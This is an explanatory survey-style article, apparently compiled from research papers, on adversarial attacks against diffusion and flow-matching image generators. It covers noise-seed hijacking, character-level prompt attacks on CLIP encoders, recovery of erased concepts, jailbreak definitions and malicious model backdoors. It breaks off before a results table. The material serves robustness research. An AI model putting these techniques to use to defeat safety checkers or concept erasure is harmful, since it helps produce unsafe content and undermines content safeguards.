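# Adversarial robustness of diffusion and flow-matching generative models

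## How do diffusion and flow-matching models work, and what counts as an attack on them?

Diffusion models and flow-matching models are neural networks that generate new data by turning random noise, in many small steps, into something that resembles their training examples. Many well-known image generators work this way, and *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (Lipman, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) lists video, speech, audio, proteins and robotics among the other uses of flow matching. Adversarial robustness is how well such a model keeps working properly when someone deliberately interferes with it. An attacker might reword the prompt, change a source image too slightly to see, slip bad examples into the training data, or tamper with the weights (the numbers the network has learned).

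Research on attacks against these models grew out of work on image classifiers, where faint pixel changes can cause a model to mislabel an image it would otherwise label correctly. Generators are a more complicated case because attackers can interfere with them in more places and a prompt rarely has only one correct image.

### From noise to data

Classical generators map noise to data in a single step. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) contrasts this with a gradual mapping, which forms coarse structure first and then refines it into fine detail. Flow matching is the easiest gradual method to write down.

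Take a training example $x$, say a photograph stored as a long list of pixel values, and draw a list $e$ of equally many independent Gaussian random numbers. A straight line joins them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,e + t\,x$$

The point on the line is pure noise $e$ at time $t=0$, the photograph $x$ at $t=1$, and a mixture of the two in between. Differentiating with respect to $t$ gives its velocity, $x - e$, which is constant.

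A generator, though, has to start from noise without knowing which $x$ it is heading for. As *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) points out, moving noise to one given example is easy, while moving the whole noise distribution onto the whole data distribution is hard. Flow matching gets from the easy problem to the hard one by regression. A network $v_\theta(x_t, t)$ receives only the mixed point and the time, and training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to minimise

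$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,e,\,x}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_t, t) - (x - e) \big\|^2$$

with $t$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

Lines from many noise-data pairs pass through the same point, each with its own velocity. The average of these velocities minimises the squared error, so the network learns the mean velocity $\mathbb{E}[x - e \mid x_t]$, as *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) explains. Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, proved that following this averaged velocity field reproduces the intended sequence of distributions from noise to (approximately) data. They also proved that the loss on individual examples has the same gradients as a loss against the true averaged field, which is intractable to compute directly.

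To generate something, draw fresh noise and follow the field. The simplest numerical recipe is Euler's method, which cuts the time from 0 to 1 into $n$ steps of length $h = 1/n$ and repeats

$$x_{t+h} = x_t + h\,v_\theta(x_t, t)$$

Each step costs one evaluation of the network, the unit in which *StocBench* (2026) counts the price of sampling.

Why not take a single step, if the lines are straight? Because the lines are straight only for individual pairs. The learned field has to average over conflicting directions, and *Optimal Transport Flow Matching by Design* (2026) traces the curved sampling paths to exactly this. A toy case makes it concrete. Suppose the data consist of just two numbers, −1 and +1, equally common. The exact field is then

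$$v(z, t) = \frac{\tanh\!\big(tz/(1-t)^2\big) - z}{1-t}$$

When sampling starts from a noise value of 0.6, the initial velocity points towards 0, because the noise at $t=0$ gives no information about the data value and the average of the data is 0. A single Euler step therefore ends at 0, a value that never occurs in the data. For photographs, the equivalent would be a blur of the whole training set. Two steps end at 0.54. With four steps, the sample first moves towards 0, then turns back and ends at 1.00. Four steps from −0.6 end at −1.00.

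### Diffusion models and the other parts of a generator

Diffusion models, which came first, also train on mixtures of data and noise, usually in the form $x_t = a_t x + s_t e$ with $a_t^2 + s_t^2 = 1$, so the noise fades along a curve instead of a straight line. Data is at $t = 1$ here, as in the formula above, though most diffusion papers put it at $t = 0$. The network predicts the noise, with the loss $\| e - e_\theta(x_t, t) \|^2$. The original derivation multiplied this loss by a time-dependent weight, which Ho and colleagues dropped because the samples were better without it (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024, *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*).

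Given $x_t$ and $t$, we can compute the predicted velocity from the predicted noise, and vice versa. The guide by Lipman and colleagues shows that diffusion training is equivalent to flow matching with a particular path and choice of network output. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (Ranganath and Singhal, 2026) also treats both as ways of learning one time-dependent vector field.

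Euler sampling is deterministic, so the same starting noise and prompt give the same output. Stochastic sampling adds fresh noise along the way, and a correction that pushes the sample back towards likelier values. In theory, the amount of added noise doesn't change the distribution of outputs. According to Lipman and colleagues, some amounts work better in practice because the network is imperfect and the steps are finite, and the best amount has to be found by theory or trial. An attacker who knows the starting noise of a deterministic sampler can optimise against a fixed function, whereas an attack on a stochastic sampler has to work across many random draws.

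Consistency models save time by predicting the end of a sampling path directly from any point $x_t$ on it, which skips most of the path. They learn to do this by giving matching predictions at neighbouring points of the same path. *Align Your Flow* (Sabour, Fidler and Kreis, 2025) shows that adding sampling steps eventually makes a consistency model's samples worse, because each extra step adds noise to the predicted clean output and predicts again, and the errors accumulate. In the paper's analysis of Gaussian data with standard deviation 0.5, a slightly imperfect model gave its best samples at two steps. To address this, the paper uses flow maps, which are networks that can jump between any two times on the path rather than only to the end.

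A working text-to-image system has several more parts:

- A latent autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a smaller array, the decoder turns such an array back into an image, and generation happens in the compressed latent space between them.
- A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. In the latent diffusion design that Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, describe, these vectors enter the generator through cross-attention, layers in which each image location takes a weighted mix of the text vectors.
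- The generator itself is usually a U-Net or a transformer. A U-Net shrinks the array and expands it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. A transformer cuts the array into patches and lets every patch draw on every other.

Many systems also use classifier-free guidance, which computes the prediction with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference.

The text encoder and autoencoder give attackers more parts to target. An attacker without access to the generator's weights may still have a public copy of one of these components and can attack it alone.

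### What the attacker changes, knows and wants

We can write the generator as $G(c, e; \theta)$, where $c$ is the conditioning (a prompt, a source image, a camera view), $e$ is the initial noise and $\theta$ is the weights. An attack is defined by which of these the attacker changes, how much the attacker knows, and what the attacker is trying to achieve.

The prompt is the most exposed part, since every user can type one. It is also hard to optimise because text is discrete, so attackers search over words and characters, or optimise the text vectors and then look for words with similar vectors. A source image is easier to optimise because its pixel values can change by tiny amounts. The initial noise usually comes from a random number generator, but anyone who runs the sampler or can set the seed can choose it. If the developer collects training images from the open web, people with no access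 to the finished model can tamper with the training data. An attacker can also alter a model's weights before sharing them. Truong and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a pre-trained model, make manipulated models easier to spread.

Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has the parameters, architecture and code, as is common with open models. A black-box attacker sees only finished images, which they call the hardest and most realistic setting. Their gray-box attacker can read the network's intermediate results at each denoising step but doesn't have the weights. An attacker can also combine levels by building a perturbation with full access to a public model and then trying it on a closed one.

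An untargeted attack succeeds if the model fails in any way, such as by producing a smear instead of an edited portrait. A targeted attack must produce a specific output chosen by the attacker, which is generally harder. Wei and colleagues reserve the word "jailbreak" for inputs that get unsafe content past a safety checker, and distinguish these from adversarial attacks, which aim at incorrect results. The two differ in purpose, but their techniques overlap heavily, so it makes sense to treat both as attacks. Membership inference tries to determine whether a given picture was in the training data. It doesn't change the generator's behaviour, so it is a question of privacy rather than robustness.

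"Attacker" describes a technical role here, without moral judgement. For example, an artist who adds a faint pattern to her own drawings so that an imitation model fails on them is mathematically running an untargeted attack on the source image. Researchers call such a pattern a protective perturbation.

### The budget, and one step of PGD

If attackers could replace the source image outright, every generator would fail and the question would be empty. So experiments set a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ (a different quantity from the noise $e$). For a source image $s$ and a change $\delta$, the usual rule is

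$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

which means that no pixel value may move by more than $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, on the scale where black is 0 and white is 1, each value can move by about 3% of the range.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to spend the budget. Choose a function $J(s+\delta)$ that grows as the attacker gets closer to the goal. For an untargeted attack it could be the distance between the attacked output and the clean output; for a targeted one, the negative distance to the chosen output. One update is

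$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta J(s+\delta_k)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value helps the attack, and the sign keeps only that direction. The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips every entry of the result to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. For example, if $\epsilon = 8/255$ and a pixel value has already moved by 7/255, a step of 2/255 would take it to 9/255, so the clipping returns it to 8/255. A second clipping keeps $s+\delta$ a valid image. The attacker repeats this update tens or hundreds of times.

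An attacker needs only one pass through one network to compute each gradient for a classifier, but the exact gradient for a 50-step generator runs back through 50 network evaluations, which takes a lot of memory and time. Attackers therefore often use a substitute, such as raising the training loss at a randomly drawn time or pushing the autoencoder's latent array away from its correct value. If the attack fails, the defence may look strong only because the substitute was poor.

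### When is an output wrong?

A classifier $f$ is robust at an input $s$ if $f(s+\delta) = f(s)$ for every perturbation $\delta$ within the budget. Each input has one correct label, so an attack succeeds if the classifier no longer outputs it.

Generators have no definition of failure this simple. The same prompt with different noise can give two different but equally acceptable pictures of a dog, so a changed output doesn't prove that the model failed. In the toy case above, an attacker who turns a +1 into a −1 has moved the output as far as the data allow, yet the result is still a perfectly good sample. One criterion fixes the noise and requires $G(c', e; \theta)$ to stay close to $G(c, e; \theta)$ when $c'$ is a slightly altered $c$, but this counts harmless variation as failure. A second compares whole distributions of outputs, which allows for harmless variation but can miss rare, severe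 failures. A third uses some judge to determine whether the output still does its job. This is probably closest to what people care about, and it works well for a robot arm that either picks up the cup or doesn't. For pictures, it leaves the problem of how the judge should decide what counts as failure.

A small edit to a prompt is a fair test of robustness only if it preserves the prompt's meaning. Limiting the size of the edit, as image attacks limit changes to pixels, cannot guarantee this. For example, changing "cat" to "car" alters only one letter, but the picture should change.

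### The usual measurements

Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker achieves the stated goal. It measures the right thing, but the number depends on who decides whether a trial succeeded, how often the generator fails without an attack, and how many attempts count as one trial. An attack that works on 10% of single attempts works at least once in 20 independent attempts about 88% of the time, so two papers can report 10% and 88% for the same attack.

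Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image classifier called Inception turns every image into a feature vector, and FID measures how far apart the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets lie:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better. FID is computed without the prompts. Suppose an attack makes all requests for dogs return cats and all requests for cats return dogs. With equal numbers of both requests, the set of images can be just as good as before, and FID hardly changes. A backdoor activated by one rare word also goes undetected if the test prompts don't contain that word.

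Text-image agreement scores would catch the swapped cats and dogs. The common ones use CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, and report the cosine similarity between the two vectors. These scores detect which objects are present better than how they are arranged, so "a cube on a sphere" and "a sphere on a cube" can get similar scores. They also inherit CLIP's weaknesses, so they are unreliable if the attacker optimised against CLIP, which some generators use as their text encoder.

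### Two meanings of "adversarial"

"Adversarial" also has a second meaning in this literature, which causes confusion. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a second network called the discriminator learns to tell real data from generated data while the generator learns to fool it. Builders of fast diffusion and flow models often add such a discriminator to sharpen the images, and they call this adversarial training, though "discriminator training" is clearer. Sabour and colleagues use the word in this sense, to make claims about image quality, when they report that their text-to-image model beats all "non-adversarially trained" few-step samplers and that "adversarial finetuning" improves it further.

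Adversarial training in the security sense exposes the network to worst-case input changes:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta;\, \delta)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack, typically a few steps of PGD, and the outer minimisation trains the network to withstand it. A discriminator scores outputs and sets no limit on input perturbations, so there is no particular reason to expect training with one to protect against attacks.

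The word "robust" needs the same care. Lipman and colleagues (2022) describe flow matching as a more robust and stable way to train on diffusion paths than the older score-matching loss. They mean that training goes more smoothly, and their experiments don't include an attacker.

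## How does a small change grow into a different output?

Changing the prompt or source image alters the velocity field at every step of sampling, while changing the initial noise moves only the starting point. Either change separates the attacked sampling path from the clean one. The gap then widens where neighbouring velocities point apart and narrows where they point towards each other.

### An upper limit on the growth

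Let $x_t$ be the clean path, $y_t$ the attacked path from the same noise, and $D(t)$ the distance between them. Suppose the attack changes the velocity by at most $b$ at every point and time. Suppose also that the clean field is $L$-Lipschitz in $x$, meaning that the velocities at two points differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the points. Then

$$\frac{dD}{dt} \le L\,D(t) + b$$

The first term comes from the gap that already exists, and the second is the attack's direct push. Since $D(0)=0$, the gap can never exceed the solution of the same equation with an equals sign, so

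$$D(1) \le b\,\frac{\exp(L)-1}{L}$$

This is a case of Grönwall's inequality. With $L=2$ and $b=0.1$, the output can move by at most about 0.32, compared with 0.1 if the push were not amplified. *Learning a Flow to Self-Supervised Representations* (2026) gives the limit for a change to the initial noise alone. Two outputs are at most $\exp(L)$ times as far apart as their starting points, or about 7.4 times for $L=2$.

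In the matching worst case with ten Euler steps, each step multiplies the existing gap by 1.2 and adds 0.01. The final gap is about 0.26, slightly below 0.32 because the growth compounds only ten times. An error of 0.01 made only at the first step grows over the remaining nine steps to $0.01 \times 1.2^9 \approx 0.052$, about five times as large as the same error made only at the last step.

Kunkel (2025), in *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees*, uses the field $v = Lx$ to show that a constant push can reach the bound exactly, so $L$ alone can't give a tighter one. But a field that shrinks gaps can have the same $L$ as one that grows them. For $v = -2x$, $L$ is also 2, but each Euler step multiplies the gap by 0.8. The same constant push ends at 0.045, and an error from the first step nearly disappears. Real fields shrink gaps at some times and places and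 grow them at others. In *DRIFT* (2026), an attack on robot-control models, a change injected at one early step first shrank and then grew about threefold.

### Two data points and the boundary between them

The toy data from the previous section, with the field $v(x,t) = \big(\tanh(tx/(1-t)^2) - x\big)/(1-t)$, show how this happens. A path that starts at 0 stays at 0 by symmetry, and paths cannot cross, so every positive start ends at +1 and every negative start at −1. Shifting the initial noise from −0.05 to +0.05 therefore flips the output. Following the two paths exactly gives:

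| Time $t$ | Path from −0.05 | Path from +0.05 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.38 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The slope of the velocity at $x=0$ explains the pattern. It is −1 at the start, passes zero at $t \approx 0.38$, and reaches 2 at $t=0.5$ and 95 at $t=0.8$. Near a data point, the slope is strongly negative late in the flow, so the field pulls nearby paths toward it. Shifting a starting point of 1.5 by 0.1 has no effect on the output.

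The effect of a small change therefore depends on how close the start lies to a boundary between modes (clusters of similar data). About 8% of random draws in this example fall within 0.1 of the boundary. In image models, an attacker can move the start much further. Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used latent diffusion model, starts from $4 \times 64 \times 64 = 16{,}384$ random numbers. Suppose a flat boundary runs through that space and the direction perpendicular to it depends equally on all of them. Changing every number by 0.1, up or down as needed, moves the start by $0.1 \times \sqrt{16{,}384} = 12.8$ towards the boundary, while random draws have a standard deviation of only 1 in that direction. Small changes to many numbers can clearly add up to a large one, although nobody has shown that real boundaries are flat.

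The slope in the toy case grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1, so the growth bound becomes infinite and therefore useless. In *Error Bounds for Flow Matching Methods*, Benton, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2023) expect the Lipschitz constant to explode near the data for most practical distributions. They prove that, for sufficiently regular data, a little Gaussian smoothing keeps the total amplification polynomial in the amount of smoothing. But their guarantee concerns the average training error over random starts, and an attacker can choose a start or source image where the error is unusually large.

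Capping $L$ limits how much an attacker can amplify a small change. *Robustness and Structure Preservation in Flow-Based Generative Models via Wasserstein Path-Space Divergences* (2024) argues that a cap may improve stability and prevent exact memorisation, but with some approximation error. In the toy case, a smoother field leaves more outputs between modes. With $L=2$, the starts that end between −0.9 and +0.9 must fill an interval at least $1.8/7.4 \approx 0.24$ wide. If that interval is centred on 0, about 10% of draws land in it and produce values that are not in the data.

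### What fresh noise changes

With a deterministic sampler, but not a stochastic one, the sign of a tiny number determines the outcome. In the DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit model) formula that Wei and colleagues give, one coefficient sets how much fresh noise the sampler adds at each step. Setting it to zero makes the sampler deterministic, and a particular larger value reproduces the original stochastic diffusion sampler. Both use the same network without retraining.

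For the two-point data, a stochastic sampler that exactly reverses the noising process and has reached $x$ at time $t$ will end at +1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\Big(1+\tanh\!\big(tx/(1-t)^2\big)\Big)$$

At $t=0$ the chance of +1 is one half for every $x$, so an attacker who shifts only the initial noise cannot change it. The same shift from −0.05 to +0.05 at $t=0.5$ raises the chance from 45% to 55%. Samplers that add less fresh noise fall between this case and the deterministic one.

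An attack through the conditioning is harder to remove, because it pushes the sample at every step. Fresh noise still helps. Kunkel explains that the random motion prevents errors from propagating exponentially, and that Girsanov's theorem bounds the damage by the accumulated squared difference between the two fields, without an exponential factor. Suppose the sampler adds noise of constant strength 1 over the whole path, and the push is again at most 0.1. A standard calculation then shows that the attack can change the probability of any outcome by at most 5 percentage points, however large $L$ is. At noise strength 0.1 the limit is 50 points, which is hardly any protection. These limits apply to probabilities over many draws, so any single output may still change completely.

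Fresh noise no longer protects the model if the attacker can predict or replace it, because the sampler then becomes a fixed function again.

### Why attackers avoid gradients through the whole sampler

An attacker who wants to optimise the finished image directly needs to know how it responds to the start. For $n$ Euler steps the chain rule gives a product of $n$ matrices,

$$\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial x_0} = \Big(I+\tfrac1n J_{n-1}\Big)\cdots\Big(I+\tfrac1n J_1\Big)\Big(I+\tfrac1n J_0\Big)$$

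where $J_k$ holds the derivatives of the velocity at step $k$. Computing it backwards requires the network's internal values from every step, which the attacker must either keep in memory or compute again. *VOID* (2026), which tests an image protection against an unusually strong attacker, reports about 79 GB of memory on a single A100 graphics processor for just 15 steps. That attacker also retrained the autoencoder and the U-Net, which accounts for part of the memory.

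Even an exact gradient can be useless to an attacker. In the toy case, every start between 0 and 1 ends at exactly +1, so the derivative of the output with respect to the start is zero throughout that range. An attacker starting at 0.6 can't use it to find the boundary at 0. Images vary within a mode, so their gradients aren't exactly zero, but those gradients may mostly reflect harmless variation.

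For attacks on a source image $s$, the usual way round this is to raise the training loss at random times. In flow-matching form the attacker maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,e}\,\big\|v_\theta\big((1-t)e + t(s+\delta),\,t\big) - (s+\delta-e)\big\|^2$$

over the allowed changes $\delta$. Each draw of $t$ and $e$ needs one pass forward and one pass back through the network, and the average over draws gives the correct gradient of this loss. As *Make the Most of Everything* (2025) describes, an attack called AdvDM runs PGD directly on the U-Net, while another called PhotoGuard attacks both the encoder and the U-Net.

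This loss rewards large errors in any direction, but errors in different directions partly cancel along a sampling path. In the ten-step example above, pushes that all point the same way produce a gap of 0.26, while pushes of the same size with random signs typically produce about 0.09. According to the survey *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (2024), an attack called ACE addresses this by making the errors follow one consistent pattern. *DIA* (2025) collects partial gradients one step at a time to attack deterministic inversion, the procedure that runs a sampler backwards from an image to its starting noise.

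### Attacks on the initial noise

The random-time loss cannot be used to choose the initial noise, because it samples its own noise. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) therefore computes gradients through the sampler. Its method, SAGE, starts from a random noise array and searches for a change to it that makes a prompt such as "A photo of a cat" produce no recognisable cat. Gradients vanished over hundreds of sampling steps, so SAGE adds a shortcut during the search by replacing an intermediate state with a mix of 90% its usual value and 10% the change being optimised. It removes the shortcut before generating the final image.

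A group of image classifiers tested whether the object was present, and three human annotators checked the results. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, over 20 object categories, the human-verified success rate was 80.7% for SAGE and 12.5% for ordinary PGD. PGD's rate was 64.3% according to the classifiers, so most of its apparent successes were classifier errors, and the generator was still working properly. SAGE's result also depended heavily on the choice of classifiers. In a smaller test, adding a classifier trained on outlines raised the share of genuine failures from 32.5% to 77.5%.

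The attacker could change each number in the noise array by up to 1, a full standard deviation, so the total change could be as large as the array itself. Liu and colleagues tested whether the altered noise still looked Gaussian and classed 12.7% of SAGE's successful noises as outliers, against 75.0% for PGD. Counting only human-verified successes that also passed this test gives success rates of roughly 70% for SAGE and 3% for PGD. The test covers only the mean, variance and shape of the distribution of values. Rearranging the same numbers into a highly unnatural pattern would not change the result, so 12.7% is probably too low.

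Some of these failures also happen without an attacker. For five especially brittle categories, random noise produced unrelated images 9.2% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 50.5% of the time on GLIDE, an older diffusion model. The noises that failed formed connected regions, which is consistent with some starting points getting stuck near a boundary. Failures don't require long sampling paths, since SAGE also succeeded 85.0% of the time on StyleGAN-XL, a GAN that generates images in one pass.

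You, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionHijack*, replaced the random number generator instead of using optimisation, as a malicious software package could. When the attacker knew the prompt in advance, the victim's image matched the planned one in all 100 trials on each of three Stable Diffusion models, with a structural similarity index (SSIM) of 1.00, where 1 means identical. This is expected when the weights, prompt and noise are the same. The more informative result is that the match stayed perfect at two settings with fresh noise, because the attacker controlled that noise too.

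The attack was much weaker with an unknown prompt. At the usual guidance strength of 7.5, SSIM was 0.222, compared with 0.109 when the noise came from a trustworthy source. The paper's claim that the attack works independently of the prompt is therefore too strong. Its proposed defence, a quantum random number generator, brought similarity back to normal levels, though You and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper hardware generators would also stop a fixed seed. None of these generators would stop an attacker who can run code on the machine from tampering with something else. A user might also notice the attack if the same prompt produced the same picture twice.

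Attackers with less access can sometimes set or recover the initial noise too. *Noise as a Probe* (2026) points out that generation functions in the popular diffusers library let users supply the initial noise. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) recovers the seed behind a published image by comparing the encoded image with the noise from candidate seeds. This works because the initial noise leaves a trace in the finished image.

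Inversion can also find a starting noise for a chosen image. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024) applied it to versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which nine methods had supposedly erased concepts such as churches or nudity. The paper found starting noises that reproduced images of the erased concepts with a typical pixel error of about 6% of the range or less. These noises were nearly as likely under the Gaussian distribution as those found for ordinary images. But the likelihood of a Gaussian noise array depends only on its length as a vector, so this is another weak test of whether random sampling would find it. The search also started from the target image, so it shows that the weights can still produce that image but gives little evidence of how often a user would see it.

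Neither Liu and colleagues nor You and colleagues tested flow-matching models. There is indirect evidence that the initial noise offers similar control in those models. *Noise-Level Diffusion Guidance* (2025) optimises this noise to get better images, and its method runs unmodified on the flow-matching generators Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. Noise optimised on one diffusion model can also be used as the starting noise for another, so an attacker might be able to prepare it on a public model.

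## How easily do prompt changes break the output, and do erased concepts stay erased?

An attack on the prompt, unlike one on the initial noise, has to pass through the text encoder. A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the encoder turns each token into a vector. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder from CLIP. According to *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (2023), this encoder accepts at most 77 tokens and typically produces 768 numbers for each. Shorter prompts are padded to 77 tokens, so the generator receives $77 \times 768 = 59{,}136$ numbers, which are called the prompt's embedding.

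Cross-attention then gives each image location its weighted mix of these vectors. Wei and colleagues write the mix as

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

Each row of $Q$ is a vector of length $d$ computed from one image location, while $K$ and $V$ come from the text vectors. The product $QK^\top$ scores how well each location matches each token, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

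Classifier-free guidance strengthens the push that a changed prompt gives the sample at every step. With guidance strength $w$ and an empty prompt $\varnothing$, the sampler follows

$$v(\varnothing) + w\,\big(v(c) - v(\varnothing)\big)$$

Replacing the prompt $c$ with $c'$ changes this velocity by $w\,(v(c') - v(c))$. At the usual guidance strength of $w = 7.5$, a prompt attack changes the velocity at any given point 7.5 times as much as it would without guidance.

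### Typing errors and searched edits

A typing error matters because it changes the tokens. "Bicycle" is a common word, but "bic)cle", an example from *CAHS-Attack* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2025), breaks into fragments that rarely appear together in the encoder's training data. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) notes that CLIP's text encoders link words to visual attributes well but do worse on language benchmarks than BERT and RoBERTa, which were trained on text alone.

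Replacing letters with look-alikes also changes the tokens. A Cyrillic "а" looks the same as a Latin "a" but has a different character code. A human reader still sees the original prompt, so a wrong picture is clearly the model's failure.

Accidental errors in prompts seem to do little harm on average. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) tested current generators on altered descriptions, and the average CLIP score of FLUX-1.1-Pro (cosine similarity multiplied by 100) fell from 32.05 to 32.00. This average can hide individual failures.

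Errors are more visible when the prompt asks for lettering in the picture. In *Imag-Eval* (2026), typos in the prompt made the drawn text deviate much more from the request at most difficulty levels. In about 30% of the failures, the model drew a different misspelling from the one requested. *MMDT* (2025) added distractions to prompts, such as a description of a word spelled like the one the model should draw. Every model except Flux drew the right text less than 30% of the time. But the test kept only the 500 of 1,000 candidate prompts that were hardest for other generators, so ordinary users would see fewer failures.

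An attacker can search for the characters that do the most damage. The best-known early method comes from Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*. Their attacker has a copy of the text encoder $\tau$ and never runs the generator, which is why they call the attack query-free. The attacker adds a "word" of five characters to the prompt $c$ and looks for the altered prompt $c'$ that minimises

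$$\cos\big(\tau(c),\, \tau(c')\big)$$

Zhuang and colleagues tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 20 prompts and 10 images per prompt, and scored each image against the original prompt:

| Five added characters | CLIP score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.277 |
| Random | 0.271 |
| Greedy search | 0.255 |
| PGD | 0.226 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.203 |

The genetic algorithm mutates a population of candidates and keeps the best. The characters it found lowered the score about twelve times as much as random ones, so the encoder is robust to most nonsense characters but has weaknesses that a search can find.

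A few characters added to the end of a prompt can affect the image because they change the vectors for the end marker and padding, which in a short prompt make up most of the 77 vectors that the U-Net reads. The vectors for the original words stay the same because CLIP's text encoder reads from left to right. One of the searched strings turned a bicycle against a brick wall into something like the film robot WALL-E. The string began with the letter E, so Zhuang and colleagues checked whether it had just completed the robot's name. Adding only "E" or "WALLE" barely changed the score, from 0.293 to 0.297 and 0.291 respectively, while the full string lowered it to 0.217.

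They also built a targeted version that removes one object from the picture. To remove a young man, they wrote ten sentences ending in "and a young man", deleted the phrase from each, and compared the embeddings before and after. They kept only the dimensions on which all ten differences had the same sign. If the signs were random, about 1 dimension in 500 would pass this test. The attack then minimises the cosine similarity on only those dimensions. The score between the images and the unwanted object fell from 0.229 to 0.186. The only evidence that everything else stayed in place is example pictures. *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (2024) instead used the text encoder to make an object of the attacker's choice appear, by replacing words or adding a suffix.

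More recent searches do far more damage. Xia and colleagues use a genetic algorithm to replace three characters in the prompt, then a tree search to append three more, again with access only to the text encoder. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the prompt "A photo of [class name]", their attack lowered the CLIP score from 0.279 to 0.149 and raised FID from 18.5 to 118.9. On longer, more detailed prompts, it lowered the CLIP score from 0.318 to 0.253. In the same tests, the genetic attack of Zhuang and colleagues lowered the score only to 0.257 on short prompts and had no effect on long ones.

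Most of the damage came from the replaced letters. They alone lowered the short-prompt score to 0.163, while the appended characters alone left it at 0.259. This makes the short-prompt result less impressive than it looks, since a human illustrator might not recognise "tench", a five-letter fish name, after three replacements either. The long prompts are a fairer test because the surrounding words still help the reader, and the attack was much weaker on them.

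### Generators with several text encoders

A second text encoder could help if it encoded the altered prompt correctly. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) has two, both from CLIP. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) attacked them together by searching for character edits that moved both embeddings away from the original, and scored the resulting images with a third CLIP model. Replacing the two encoders with versions hardened against such edits gave significantly higher scores for prompts with one or more edits. So the attack works against two encoders, and much of the weakness lies in the encoders rather than in the U-Net that uses their output.

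Two CLIP encoders probably share many weaknesses, since they were trained on the same kind of task. Flux, a family of flow-matching transformers, adds Google's T5, which was trained only on text, so an attacker would have to find characters that mislead two quite different encoders. The small change in FLUX-1.1-Pro's score is encouraging, but that test used generic alterations rather than a search against the model's own encoders. Random characters had little effect on Stable Diffusion 1.4 either. A second encoder also gives a malicious supplier another place to plant a backdoor.

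### Removing a concept from the weights

Concept erasure changes a trained model so that it no longer produces a named concept, such as nudity, an artist's style or a particular object. The alternative, deleting the relevant training images and training again, is very expensive for a large generator. Successful erasure must remove the concept under ordinary prompts, leave the model's other abilities intact, and withstand attempts to bring the concept back. Researchers have repeatedly recovered supposedly erased concepts in tests.

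Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), an influential early method from 2023, trains the model towards a new target. In the notation of Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, let $p_c$ be the original model's prediction for the concept and $p_\varnothing$ its prediction for an empty prompt. The target is

$$p^* = p_c - \eta\,(p_c - p_\varnothing)$$

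With $\eta=1$, the model learns to treat the concept's name as an empty prompt, and with larger values it learns to steer away from the concept. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) skips this training and directly calculates new matrices for computing $K$ and $V$ in cross-attention, so that the concept's name no longer has its usual effect.

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) argues that methods like these fail on Flux because it differs from Stable Diffusion in several ways at once. Flux uses flow matching, a transformer instead of a U-Net, T5 as an additional text encoder, and rotary position embedding, which marks the positions of text and image tokens by rotating their vectors. Flow matching is probably the least important difference, because predicted noise and predicted velocity can be converted into each other, so ESD's target works for either.

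The way text enters the network probably matters more. In the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4, text enters only through cross-attention, and every layer receives the same text vectors. Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 process text and image tokens together and update both from block to block. A matrix that neutralises the encoder's vector for "church" may therefore have no effect several blocks later, because the vector has changed by then.

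Li and colleagues tested several methods, including their own, CeFlune, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on Stable Diffusion 3, a flow-matching transformer. "Absent" below is the percentage of images in which a detector didn't find the erased concept, averaged over six concepts. The CLIP score, computed on 200 ordinary captions, measures how much general ability the model retains.

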